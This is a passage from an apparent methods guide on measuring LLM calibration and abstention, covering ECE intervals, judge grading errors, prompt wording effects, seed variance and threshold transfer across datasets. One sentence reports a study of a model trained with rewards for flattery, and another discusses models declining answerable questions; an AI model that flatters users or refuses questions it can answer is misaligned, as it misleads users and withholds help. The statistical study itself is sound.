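Bootstrap intervals for ECE, which come from resampling the questions, work poorly when the true error is small. Measured ECE is already too high on average, and resampling adds more noise. The interval also almost never includes zero, even for a perfectly calibrated system, because nearly every resample has some gap between confidence and accuracy. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that the interval may not even contain the original estimate.

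After rescaling, the probe in Alves and Vermeersch's test had an ECE of 0.6 points, with a bootstrap interval of 0.5 to 1.3. With the same number of answers, a perfectly calibrated score in ten equally filled bins would have an ECE of about 0.6 or 0.7 points from noise alone. The result is compatible with perfect calibration, even though the interval excludes zero.

*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) develops a confidence interval for the debiased estimate, and this interval can include zero. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the estimated error was 4.5 points. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0 to 11.3, which excludes zero and would suggest that the model is miscalibrated, while the new interval ran from 0 to 8.3. In simulations with 100 data points, the bootstrap interval missed the true value too often when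 the error was small, and the new interval did not.

A simpler way to test for miscalibration is to simulate a perfectly calibrated system:

1. Keep every answer's stated confidence, and mark the answer correct at random with that probability.
2. Calculate ECE with the same bins as before.
3. Repeat several thousand times. The p-value is the share of simulations with an ECE at least as high as the real one.

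For the 100 answers above, the p-value is 0.44. If the gaps stayed the same on 2,000 answers, noise would account for only about 1.4 points on average, so an ECE of 7 would be strong evidence of miscalibration.

Sun and colleagues also tested four open language models on 100 multiple-choice questions about business ethics. Three had ordinary ECEs of 7 to 14 points, but the miscalibration was not statistically significant for any of them. With so few questions, a test could easily miss a substantial error. A claim of good calibration, like a claim that two methods are equivalent, needs a margin, such as 3 points, and an interval for the calibration error whose upper limit is below that margin.

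Small differences between systems are hard to detect too. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured ECE on 1,000 questions and found 9.7 points for a base model and 10.3 after training that rewarded flattery. Each interval was about 5 points wide, and the difference wasn't significant. The test didn't pair the two models' results by question, and a paired test might have been more sensitive. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) used a paired bootstrap to compare two confidence scores in 15 combinations of model and dataset. ECE differed significantly in 11, and the other four all came from a sample of only 466 questions.

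### Calibration on answered questions only

Abstention changes which answers count toward ECE. If the system in the first ECE table gives only its 40 answers with 95% confidence, its ECE falls from 7.0 to 5.0 points. If it gives the 80 answers with a confidence of 75% or more, its ECE rises to 7.5. The stated confidences are the same as before in both cases, so neither change in ECE means that they got better or worse.

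Lower coverage also makes calibration estimates noisier, because fewer answers remain. *Coherence Under Commitment* (Mohammad and Hasan, 2026) tested small models on 204 logic problems and calculated each model's ECE only on the problems where it committed to true or false. Qwen2.5-3B had an ECE of 8.9 points, compared with 18.7 for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. But the 3B model committed on only 15 problems (7.4%), and those answers fell into two bins. With that few answers and bins, and confidences near 80%, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 12 points. Mohammad and Hasan call the larger model's better calibration a genuine improvement, but also say that two bins are too few for a meaningful assessment.

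A system can lower its ECE by choosing which inputs to decline. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, give the example of a model that is calibrated on one kind of input and miscalibrated by a fixed amount on another. Declining every input of the second kind brings the calibration error to zero. But if the model is underconfident on those inputs, they may be the ones it answers most accurately. *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024) also warns that selecting for calibration can reduce accuracy.

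To compare the calibration of two systems, a researcher should have both answer every question, record all the confidences, and calculate ECE before applying any threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* similarly scores each method on the same set of candidate answers, including those the method would withhold. A model trained to abstain may need a prompt that makes it answer anyway, but the prompt can change its confidences, so the result describes the model under that prompt.

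If some answers or confidences are still missing, the researcher can limit the comparison to questions for which both systems have them. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) had stated confidences for 1,166 questions and agreement between repeated replies for 2,451, so it compared its confidence signals on the 842 questions that had every signal. Agreement had a higher ECE than stated confidence, but it had twice the resolution and the best Brier score. The comparison is fair for those 842 questions, but the signals may behave differently on the others.

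When users see only the answers that pass the threshold, calibration among those answers matters in its own right. Fisch and colleagues measure it by plotting calibration error against coverage, starting at 5% coverage so that enough examples remain. Readers can then compare two systems at the same coverage, with the same number of answers and equal-mass bins. At 15% coverage, a test of 5,000 questions leaves 750 answers. If their confidences are spread evenly from 60% to 100%, noise alone produces an average ECE of about 4 points with 15 bins.

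## Can errors in grading create or hide the improvement?

The error rates, curves and calibration figures in the previous sections assume the judge's grades are correct. The judge is usually another language model that compares each reply with a reference answer, and it sometimes passes a wrong answer or fails a correct one. Testing more questions reduces sampling error but doesn't remove these mistakes. If they affect two methods differently, they can create a false difference between the methods, and a larger test will make that difference look more certain.

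Suppose two abstention methods both have a true selective risk of 5%, and the judge misses 10% of wrong answers. It also wrongly fails 2% of the correct answers from method A and 4% of those from method B, perhaps because B's answers are longer. Then

measured risk = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

Here *r* is the true risk, *s* is the share of wrong answers that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of correct answers that it wrongly fails. The measured risks are 4.5% + 1.9% = 6.4% for A and 4.5% + 3.8% = 8.3% for B. With 1,000 answers per method, this false gap of 1.9 points would be significant a little over a third of the time. With 10,000, the gap would be about five standard errors from zero.

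The same errors can hide a real improvement. If B's true risk were 3%, its measured risk would be 6.6%, slightly higher than A's.

Correct answers that the judge marks as wrong matter more as abstention gets better, because most of the remaining answers are correct. If 1% of the remaining answers are actually wrong and the judge marks 2% of the correct ones as wrong, about two thirds of the "errors" it reports are correct answers.

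### How the choice of judge changes rankings

Many papers have graded answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference, in the same order. The score is usually the harmonic mean of two fractions: the fraction of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and the fraction of the answer's words that match the reference. If the reference is "Paris" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris", the fractions are 1 and 1/6, and the score is 0.29. Papers often count an answer as correct only if it scores at least 0.3 or 0.5, so this correct answer would fail, while "Paris" alone would score 1.

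In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested eight kinds of confidence score on four models and four question sets. They kept the answers and scores fixed and graded the answers with seven different methods. The ranking of the eight kinds of score changed with the grading method. To find out which methods were reliable, they had four people grade each of 450 answers. The table shows how well each method agreed with these people, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

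| Judge | Agreement with each person |
|---|---|
| Another person | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| AlignScore, a small model trained to compare texts | 0.82 to 0.87 |
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | 0.20 to 0.21 |
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.5 | 0 |

The prompt had asked for a complete sentence, and few sentences score 0.5 against a reference of one or two words.

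*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compares ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 with a GPT-4o-mini judge, using two models and three question sets. The table gives the AUROC of four confidence scores for Mistral-7B's answers to 3,610 questions from Natural Questions. EigenScore and eRank both use the model's internal activations.

| Confidence score | Graded by ROUGE-L | Graded by GPT-4o-mini |
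|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy moves from last to first among these four. The paper's abstract reports a 45.9% fall for perplexity, but that percentage is relative to the lower value. The fall is 31% of the original 0.852. ROUGE-L can also make a confidence score look worse. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, perplexity and semantic entropy both had a higher AUROC with the model judge than with ROUGE-L.

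A researcher who can choose the judge after seeing the results can exploit this disagreement. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, measured how often each of 14 confidence scores ranked in the top three across several question-answering tests. Perplexity ranked in the top three 12.5% of the time when they averaged over several model judges, and 44% of the time when they used whichever grading measure suited it best. Even answer length, used as a confidence score, rose from 31% to 56%.

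### Errors that the judge shares with a confidence score

Random grading errors make all confidence scores look worse but don't favour any of them. Santilli and colleagues proved this for errors that are unrelated to the confidence score once the true correctness of the answer is known. Their result simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (*a* + *b* − 1)

where *a* is the share of passed answers that are really correct, and *b* is the share of failed answers that are really wrong. As long as *a* + *b* is greater than 1, the better score still has the higher expected AUROC, but the difference shrinks.

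Grading errors shrink the measured improvement most when few answers are wrong. Suppose the judge misgrades 10% of correct answers and 10% of wrong answers. If half the answers are wrong, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75 are measured as 0.74 and 0.70. If only a tenth are wrong, they are measured as 0.65 and 0.62, because half of the answers the judge marks wrong are actually correct. The gap is then about half its true size, so detecting it takes roughly four times as many questions.

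Grading errors that correlate with the confidence score can change how methods rank, and adding more questions won't fix this. Answer length is the best-documented cause. The probability of a whole answer falls with each added word, and in the study by Santilli and colleagues it had a rank correlation of −0.9 with length. ROUGE-L also penalises long answers, so the confidence score seems to predict errors when it and the grade are both partly measuring length. Scoring answers by length alone did well when ROUGE-L graded them but came last when language models graded them.

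A test by Janiak and colleagues shows that grading errors can create an apparent improvement. They repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, without adding new claims, and graded the results with ROUGE-L. After four repetitions, the AUROC on Natural Questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

Length can also be a real sign of error. With the model judge and example answers in the prompt, Janiak and colleagues found that the average length of Mistral's replies had an AUROC of 0.713, higher than every other score they tested except semantic entropy (0.732). A confidence score therefore shouldn't be dismissed just because it correlates with length. The researcher has to check whether the judge's mistakes, as identified by people, also vary with length.

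A method can also learn a judge's bias during training. Santilli and colleagues trained one probe on ROUGE-L grades and another on a model judge's grades. The first probe's scores correlated with answer length at −0.7, while the second's showed no correlation. A method trained and tested with the same judge may partly be learning that judge's mistakes.

Santilli and colleagues also warn against using the same model to grade answers and to help compute the confidence score. If the model scores a wrong answer as correct in both roles, it will raise the answer's confidence score and also grade the answer as correct. They expect the effect to be limited because model judges make relatively few errors, but it could still account for a small difference between methods.

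### Which replies count as abstentions

The judge also determines which replies count as abstentions, so it affects both coverage and selective risk. Janiak and colleagues used a judge that identified refusals, but they counted those refusals as hallucinations, which hides any benefit from abstaining.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows how much it can matter how replies are coded as abstentions. Moon asked 12 versions of small open models to abstain if their chance of being correct was below a stated threshold. A model judge, Qwen3-30B, decided from the content of each reply whether it was an abstention. Moon also applied a fixed rule that counts a reply as an abstention only if its first sentence contains a phrase such as "I don't know" or "not sure".

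At a threshold of 75%, the judge and the rule both counted the same 12.7% of replies as abstentions. The judge alone counted another 7.7%, which didn't declare an abstention in the first sentence. Such a reply might discuss a battle at length without giving the requested date. For nine of the 12 model versions, nearly all abstentions were undeclared.

For the released version of OLMo 3 7B, coverage was 30% by the judge's coding and 38% by the rule's coding of the same answers. With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, the model scored −0.27 with the judge's coding and −0.54 with the rule's.

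Switching from the judge to the fixed rule, which also grades correctness by matching text, changed the outcome of two of Moon's planned hypotheses:

- Moon expected models to answer more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold. With the model judge, their answer rate was 6.2 points higher in those cases, with an interval of 2.9 to 9.5. With the fixed rule, it was 3.2 points lower.
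- Moon also expected models to decline more questions they could have answered correctly than a system that declined equally many questions using the model's own estimate of whether it knew the answer. With the model judge, the share of such questions among those declined was 5.9 points lower for the models than for that system, which does not support the hypothesis. With the fixed rule, it was 17.2 points higher.

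Part of the second change comes from a smaller sample. The fixed rule found so few abstentions that only four model versions had enough for the comparison. For those four, the difference was 0.2 points with the model judge and 17.2 with the fixed rule. Grading accounts for that gap, and dropping the other eight versions accounts for the rest of the change.

On 240 randomly chosen replies, the model judge agreed with Moon's final labels 97.1% of the time, and the fixed rule agreed 83.8% of the time. Moon labelled the replies by hand without knowing which model had written them or how the judge had graded them, then resolved disagreements with a second rater, an instance of Claude.

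Even 97% agreement with hand labels isn't enough to establish very small differences. On 500 questions, Moon compared a prompt that named "I abstain" as a possible reply with a confidence threshold applied outside the model. The external threshold was ahead by 0.004 points per question at a stated threshold of 75% and by 0.006 at 90%. Changing about two grades per model version would erase the first lead, and about three would erase the second. At an error rate of 2.9%, the judge would misgrade about 14 of 500 replies, so a slight imbalance in its errors would be enough to account for either lead. The hand-labelled sample didn't include replies to the "I abstain" prompt, so the judge's error rate on those replies may be different.

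Other researchers can make the same check by counting how many grades would have to change to erase a result, then comparing that count with the judge's expected number of errors.

### Correcting a measured rate

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula for measured risk can be solved for the true risk:

*r* = (measured risk − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an equivalent formula for accuracy. Rogan and Gladen developed the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the opening example, it gives (6.4 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 5% for method A and (8.3 − 4) / (90 − 4) = 5% for method B.

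The researcher has to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each method. Using the average *f* of 3% for both would give corrected risks of 3.9% and 6.1%, which widens the false gap from 1.9 points to 2.2. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that researchers must justify sharing one labelled sample across models, and treats a large difference in *s* − *f* between models as a sign that they shouldn't share it. But a small difference doesn't make sharing safe, as this example shows, where *s* − *f* is 0.88 for A and 0.86 for B.

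To estimate *s* and *f*, people label a random sample of each method's answers. Suppose the judge has graded 1,000 of A's answers and people label 200 of them, finding 10 wrong and 190 correct. The judge had marked 9 of the 10 wrong answers and 4 of the 190 correct answers as wrong. The corrected risk is then 4.9%.

Prediction-powered inference is a simpler way to use the same labels. It starts with the judge's error rate on all the answers and adds the average difference between the human and judge grades in the sample. In the sample, people found 10 errors and the judge marked 13, a difference of −1.5 percentage points. The judge's error rate on all the answers was 6.4%, so the corrected rate is also 4.9%.

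Both corrections widen the interval because the judge's error rates are uncertain. The table gives the approximate 95% margins for method A's 1,000 answers.

| Approach | Human labels | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only, uncorrected | 0 | ±1.5 points, around the wrong value |
| Human labels only | 200 | ±3.0 points |
| Correction with *s* and *f* | 200 | ±2.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 200 | ±2.3 points |
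| Labels for every failed answer and 200 passed ones | 264 | ±1.6 points |
| Human labels for every answer | 1,000 | ±1.4 points |

Checking all 64 answers that the judge failed is efficient because it removes every wrongly failed answer, leaving the researcher to estimate only how many errors the judge missed among the 936 answers it passed. The ±1.6 is rough because a sample of 200 passed answers would contain only about one missed error.

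Estimating a grader's error rates requires a random sample of answers. Janiak and colleagues had people label 200 answers, but deliberately included many on which ROUGE-L and the model judge disagreed. People agreed with only 74% of the judge's hallucination labels and 40% of ROUGE-L's. The model judge was better on these difficult cases, but these figures would greatly overstate both graders' error rates on ordinary answers.

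### How many answers to label by hand

The number of labels depends mainly on how often people disagree with the judge and how small a difference the researcher wants to measure. For a comparison of two methods whose answers differ, the number needed per method is about

*n* = 3.84 × (*d*_A + *d*_B) / *h*²

Here *d*_A and *d*_B are the shares of A's and B's answers on which people and the judge disagree, and *h* is the margin that grading uncertainty alone may add to the difference in risk. In the opening example, the judge is wrong on 2.4% of A's answers and 4.3% of B's. Keeping the margin to 2 points takes about 640 labels per method, and keeping it to 1 point takes about 2,600. This margin is in addition to the usual sampling error.

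A sample of 100 answers per method would therefore not reveal the problem in the example. On average, it would contain two wrongly failed answers from A and four from B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 100 labels are enough for a rough estimate of the disagreement rates, which the researcher can use to plan the full sample.

Detecting a large difference takes far fewer labels. Moon applied the same kind of correction as prediction-powered inference with 20 labelled replies per model version. A model that always abstained would score zero. At a stated threshold of 75%, all 12 versions scored between −1.08 and −0.23 before the correction and between −1.14 and −0.38 after it, and all 12 corrected intervals were below zero.

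Comparing two selectors on the same set of answers at matched coverage also takes much less labelling, because only answers that one selector passes and the other doesn't affect the gap. If selectors A and B each pass 700 answers and 640 of these are the same, people need to label only the 60 that A alone passes and the 60 that B alone passes. The measured gap then contains no errors from the model judge, although it still has sampling error.

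The people who label the answers shouldn't know which method produced them. They also make mistakes, as indicated by the kappa of 0.83 to 0.86 between Santilli and colleagues' annotators. Those annotators compared each answer with a reference and were told not to use their own knowledge, so a wrong reference would mislead both them and the model judge, and no correction based on their labels could fix that error.

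### Using a second judge

Repeating the comparison with a different judge takes less work than collecting hundreds of labels. If a different method comes out ahead, the result depends on the judge. If the same method does, the evidence is stronger, but two judges can share a bias. Moon's second model judge, gpt-oss-20b, agreed with the first on 97.5% of decisions about whether a reply was an abstention. But Moon notes that nobody has tested whether the two judges would agree on the two hypotheses whose outcomes changed.

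Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend calculating AUROC separately for each of several judges and averaging the results. They found that with a single judge, the estimate's standard deviation can reach 0.04, which gives a 95% margin of about ±0.08. Using four judges with different models and prompts roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten judges added little benefit.

Averaging can't remove errors that all the judges make. Ielanskyi and colleagues checked this on COLLIE, a set of writing tasks with exact requirements that a program can verify. Most judges ranked the confidence scores differently from the program, and only the largest models with a specially adapted prompt came close. The judges often failed to allow for the many valid answers other than the reference text. When a program can check answers exactly, such as by running tests on code, it is a better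 choice than any number of model judges.

A second judge can also show where human labels are most useful. The researcher can have people label every answer the judges disagree on, plus a random sample of the answers they agree on. The random sample is needed because both judges can make the same error. To estimate the error rate, the researcher has to weight each group by its share of all answers.

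## Does the result hold for other prompts, datasets and training runs?

A 95% interval calculated over test questions shows how much a result might change with a different sample of similar questions. It is calculated with the prompt, the model and, for abstention training, the single training run held fixed. But a paper that says a method reduces hallucination usually implies that the method will also work with other prompts, on other datasets and after the model is retrained.

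| Source of variation | What changes | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Which questions of one kind are in the test | More questions |
| Replies | The model's reply to the same question | More replies per question |
| Training run | Random choices in training, such as the order of examples | More training runs |
| Prompt | Instructions and wording | More prompts |
| Dataset | Topic, difficulty and format | More datasets |
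| Model | The model that the method is applied to | More models |

Messing gives a formula for the total error of an evaluation, which adds up a variance for each source divided by the number of times the researcher sampled that source. A simplified version for the gap between two methods, extended to training runs and datasets, is

variance of the gap ≈ σ²(questions) / *N* + σ²(runs) / *S* + σ²(prompts) / *P* + σ²(datasets) / *D*

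for *N* questions, *S* training runs, *P* prompts and *D* datasets. More questions reduce only the first term. Suppose 1,000 questions give a standard error of 1 point, and training runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run, the total standard error is √(1² + 2²), or 2.2 points. Using 10,000 questions reduces it only to 2.0, but training five times and keeping the 1,000 questions reduces it to 1.3.

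### One line in the prompt

Moon's test of stated thresholds also shows how much abstention depends on the prompt. Moon tested 12 checkpoints, three each from OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The 1,000 questions came half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which covers both well-known and obscure subjects. Moon fixed five hypotheses and their tests before the main run, and added a sixth before collecting any data for it.

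The prompt used Kalai and colleagues' rule, under which the model should abstain if its probability of being correct is below *t*, the fraction of a point it earns for abstaining. On 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average abstention rate across the 12 checkpoints.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
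|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points (interval 0.4 to 1.2), although the sixth hypothesis was that abstention would rise. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points. A model that followed the rule and kept the same estimate of its chance of being correct would never abstain less at a higher threshold.

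Abstention was already at 93% with the line, so it had little room to rise. But it didn't rise without the line either. In four other open models, which abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, abstention rose by at most 3.4 points.

Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and asking for a short reply led to 9%. Accuracy may be much less sensitive to wording. When Messing tried four prompts on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, with different models, accuracy varied only from 83.9% to 85.3%.

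### More abstention or better abstention

The added line greatly reduced the number of wrong answers. When Moon told the models never to abstain, they got about 47% of these 500 questions right and 53% wrong. With the line and a threshold of 0.75, they answered 9% of the questions and got 84% of those right, which leaves fewer than two wrong answers per 100 questions. If they had answered a random 9%, they would have given about five wrong answers per 100 questions, so the models did tend to answer the questions they were more likely to get right.

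But correct answers fell from 47 to about 8 per 100 questions. The problem is clearer at a threshold of 0.5, where an answer is worth giving if it is more likely right than wrong. The models still answered only 7% of the questions. For comparison, Moon took the model's own judgement of whether its answer was correct, recalibrated it on labelled answers to the same set of questions, and then applied a threshold to it outside the model. This system answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of its answers right. Under the scoring rule, it earned 9.2 points per 100 questions more than always abstaining, while the added line earned 2.5 more.

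At matched coverage, the external threshold's answers were 2 to 4 points more accurate, but every interval for the difference included zero. Its advantage at 0.5 therefore probably comes from answering more questions rather than from better selection of which to answer. Without varying the threshold and matching coverage, a researcher could easily have mistaken the effect of one line for evidence that the model bases its decision to answer on its chance of being right.

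The models' poor estimates of their own accuracy don't fully explain these results. On 50 questions, Moon told the model the probability that its answer was correct and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. For probabilities of 60% to 85%, a model that gave the answer only when the probability exceeded the threshold would always give it at a threshold of 0.5 and never at 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the average probability of giving the answer by only about 4 percentage points, after subtracting the change in cases where the threshold should make no difference.

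The finding may not apply to the strongest models. Moon tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on short factual questions, and notes that the four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose. The added line also combines two changes, naming abstention as a possible reply and restricting the format.

The plan is also self-attested. An external timestamp shows that it existed before grading, but the models had already replied by then. Moon planned the comparison with the external threshold only after seeing the main results.

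### A trained model and a short reply

Abstention training can be just as sensitive to the prompt. Moon fine-tuned the released OLMo 3 7B model on 2,276 TriviaQA questions to answer or decline according to a stated threshold of 0.5 or 0.9. At a threshold of 0.75, which was not used in training, the model answered 1% of the test questions. When the prompt also included "Keep your reply to a few words", the model answered 93% to 94% of them in all three training runs.

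The same line raised the original model's coverage from 38% to 97%, so the training had barely changed the model's behavior with that prompt. In all of these figures, a reply counts as an abstention only if its first sentence declares one.

The trained model also answered 17% of the questions at a threshold of 0.3 but 31% at 0.5, although it should answer more at a lower threshold. Moon then trained a version on four thresholds instead of two. Its coverage fell as the threshold rose, but the short-reply line still raised coverage to 93%. Training went better on Qwen2.5-7B, where the trained model scored higher than both the original model and constant abstention at 0.75, though Moon ran this only once.

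### An "Unknown" option

Changing the list of permitted answers can have a similar effect. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" as an option to 1,000 true/false logic questions that all had a definite answer. Averaged over three commercial models, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points, to about 60%, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, the same change lowered accuracy by at most 4.2 percentage points. If a study tested only one of these formats, its conclusion would depend heavily on which one.

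When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean", the models selected the new word almost as often. In one case, the output described it as a placeholder for uncertainty.

Ling and colleagues then removed the option to decline and asked the declined questions again. The models got about 66% right, which the researchers take as evidence that the models could have answered. But random answers to true/false questions are right half the time, so a model that reliably answered a third of the questions and guessed the rest would also score about 66%. The declined questions were also harder than average: the models got 34% of them wrong, compared with about 21% of all questions. Declining them makes sense for a user who wants answers at least 75% likely to be correct, but not for one who would accept 60%.

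Repeating the test with the same prompt would not have revealed the effect. Ling and colleagues asked each question the models had declined three more times with the "Unknown" option still available, and the models chose it all three times for 66% of the questions. If the repeats had been independent, this would have happened for 8%.

### Moving a threshold to new questions

A threshold usually transfers well to other questions from the same dataset. *Knowing When to Quit*, a 2026 study of abstaining partway through a model's reasoning, set thresholds on one half of a test set to give a chosen abstention rate. On the other half, the abstention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the chosen rate on average.

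Thresholds are less reliable across datasets, where the guarantee behind a certified threshold no longer applies. Moon recalibrated the models' judgements of their own answers on TriviaQA and then applied a threshold of 0.75 to PopQA. The system answered 29% of the questions and, judging by the scores, got only about 52% of those answers right. It did worse than both always abstaining and the prompt with the added line. From PopQA to TriviaQA, the system abstained too often, answering 11% of the questions and getting about 89% of those answers right.

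Recalibration left the ranking of the answers essentially unchanged, so AUROC and AURC would not have revealed either problem. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* reports a similar case. A learned confidence score ranked answers to Natural Questions better, but a threshold based on calibration from another dataset still gave negative utility.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested 19 confidence scores this way. They set thresholds on 500 questions to catch a target share of wrong answers, then measured the share of wrong answers caught on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The table gives the average gap between the target and actual shares for five scores on Llama-3-8B, over targets from 0% to 100%.

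| Confidence score | Threshold set on TriviaQA | On Natural Questions | On GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 points | 6.5 points | 7.3 points |
| Average log-probability | 3.0 points | 9.3 points | 10.3 points |
| Model's judgement of its answer | 3.5 points | 8.7 points | 25.5 points |
| Attention score | 2.7 points | 2.7 points | 26.1 points |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 points | 18.2 points | 28.0 points |

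When thresholds were set on TriviaQA, 17 of the 19 scores had an average gap below 5 points, but when they were set on maths questions, 15 had a gap above 10 points. The effect also depends on the model. For GPT-4o-mini, thresholds from Natural Questions worked better than thresholds from TriviaQA itself for 10 of the 16 scores tested.

Bakman and colleagues also altered the prompts. Adding typos or earlier chat messages had little effect on how well most scores ranked answers, but telling the model to answer confidently made the ranking worse, especially for probability-based scores on GPT-4o-mini.

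A threshold set on one dataset can be too strict for another, as well as too lenient. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), one model answered 28.8% of the questions in ARC, a science test, with a threshold set on MMLU, and 69.5% with one set on ARC. Two other models answered none with the MMLU threshold. Transfer worked better in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), where thresholds set on one benchmark of long factual answers gave error rates roughly in line with the targets on another benchmark.

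On some datasets, no confidence threshold would help. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested models that pick out names in financial text. On familiar text, keeping only the 40% of sentences with the highest confidence scores cut the error rate from 34.3% to below 2%. On the least familiar text, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no confidence score could be used to select a reliable subset large enough to be useful.

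The quality of the input can also change. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) cut the number of video frames given to Gemini 2.0 Flash from about 18 to 6. With the same threshold, the error rate stayed at about 9%, but coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. Ortiz considers this a failure because the model's median stated confidence stayed at 0.9 despite having far less evidence. But the threshold still worked on these 300 questions for a user who cares mainly about the error rate.

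### Why three training runs say little

Variation between training runs affects abstention training and trained probes, but not scores that need no training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning models to reason in Greek, found that changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices in training, made more difference than any change to the data or method it tested. Across three seeds, the share of replies without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. If a judge counted those replies as abstentions, the seed alone could produce a large difference in coverage.

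Most papers that repeat training use three seeds, which is too few to estimate the variation between runs well. If the results of three runs are normally distributed and have a measured standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 1 to 13 points.

| Seeds | 95% interval for the true standard deviation | 95% margin for the average result |
|---|---|---|
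| 3 | 1.0 to 12.6 points | ±5.0 points |
| 5 | 1.2 to 5.7 points | ±2.5 points |
| 10 | 1.4 to 3.7 points | ±1.4 points |

The margins use the *t* distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the standard deviation. With three seeds, the usual multiplier of 1.96 would give a margin of only ±2.3 points. A method that beats a fixed baseline in all three runs still has a *p*-value of 0.25 in a sign test, because three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

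*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a test of how well AI agents can improve small language models, shows that variation between seeds can be small or large. The starting model scored 65.0% on coding. After training by one agent, it averaged 70.5% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The *t* interval runs from 66 to 75, so the improvement is probably real. After training by another agent, it averaged 63.9%, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. That interval runs from 47 to 81, so three seeds are too few to tell whether the training helped or did harm.

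Three runs are enough for a very large effect, such as the jump from 1% to over 90% coverage in Moon's trained model. For smaller effects, Moon adds a third of the variance between the three seeds to the variance from resampling questions, to account for both sources of uncertainty. Moon warns that the resulting tests may still be too lenient because they use a normal approximation.

Retraining a large model many times is often too expensive. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes instead measuring how much the score varies over the last few checkpoints of a single run. This takes little extra compute, but the checkpoints all share one seed, so their variation doesn't directly measure how much the score would differ in another run.

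### Counting datasets and models

A thousand questions from TriviaQA are good evidence about TriviaQA, but they are still only one dataset. If the gap between two methods varies from dataset to dataset, questions from the same dataset give partly overlapping evidence about new ones. The design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) takes from survey statistics, measures the overlap:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

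Here *n* is the number of questions per dataset, and ρ is the correlation between the gaps on two questions from the same dataset. Suppose a researcher uses five datasets of 1,000 questions each, exactly one of the two methods is wrong on 10% of questions, and the true gap varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Then ρ is about 0.02 and the design effect is about 21, so the 5,000 questions provide about as much evidence as 240 independent ones. Unlimited questions from the same five datasets would provide no more evidence than 250 independent ones.

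This correction applies to claims about new datasets. If a paper claims only that a method is better on average over five named datasets, accounting for the uncertainty from sampling questions within each dataset is enough.

Testing several models on each dataset can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a researcher tests four models on five datasets, and all four gain about the same amount on each dataset: 6, 4, 2, 1 and −3 points. The gain is positive in 16 of the 20 comparisons, and a sign test that treats them as independent gives a *p*-value of 0.01. A *t* interval that makes the same assumption puts the average gain between 0.5 and 3.5 points.

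To see whether the gain would carry over to other datasets, the researcher should:

1. Calculate the gap at matched coverage for each model and dataset, averaged over training runs.
2. Average the gaps over models, which leaves one value per dataset.
3. Calculate a *t* interval from those values.

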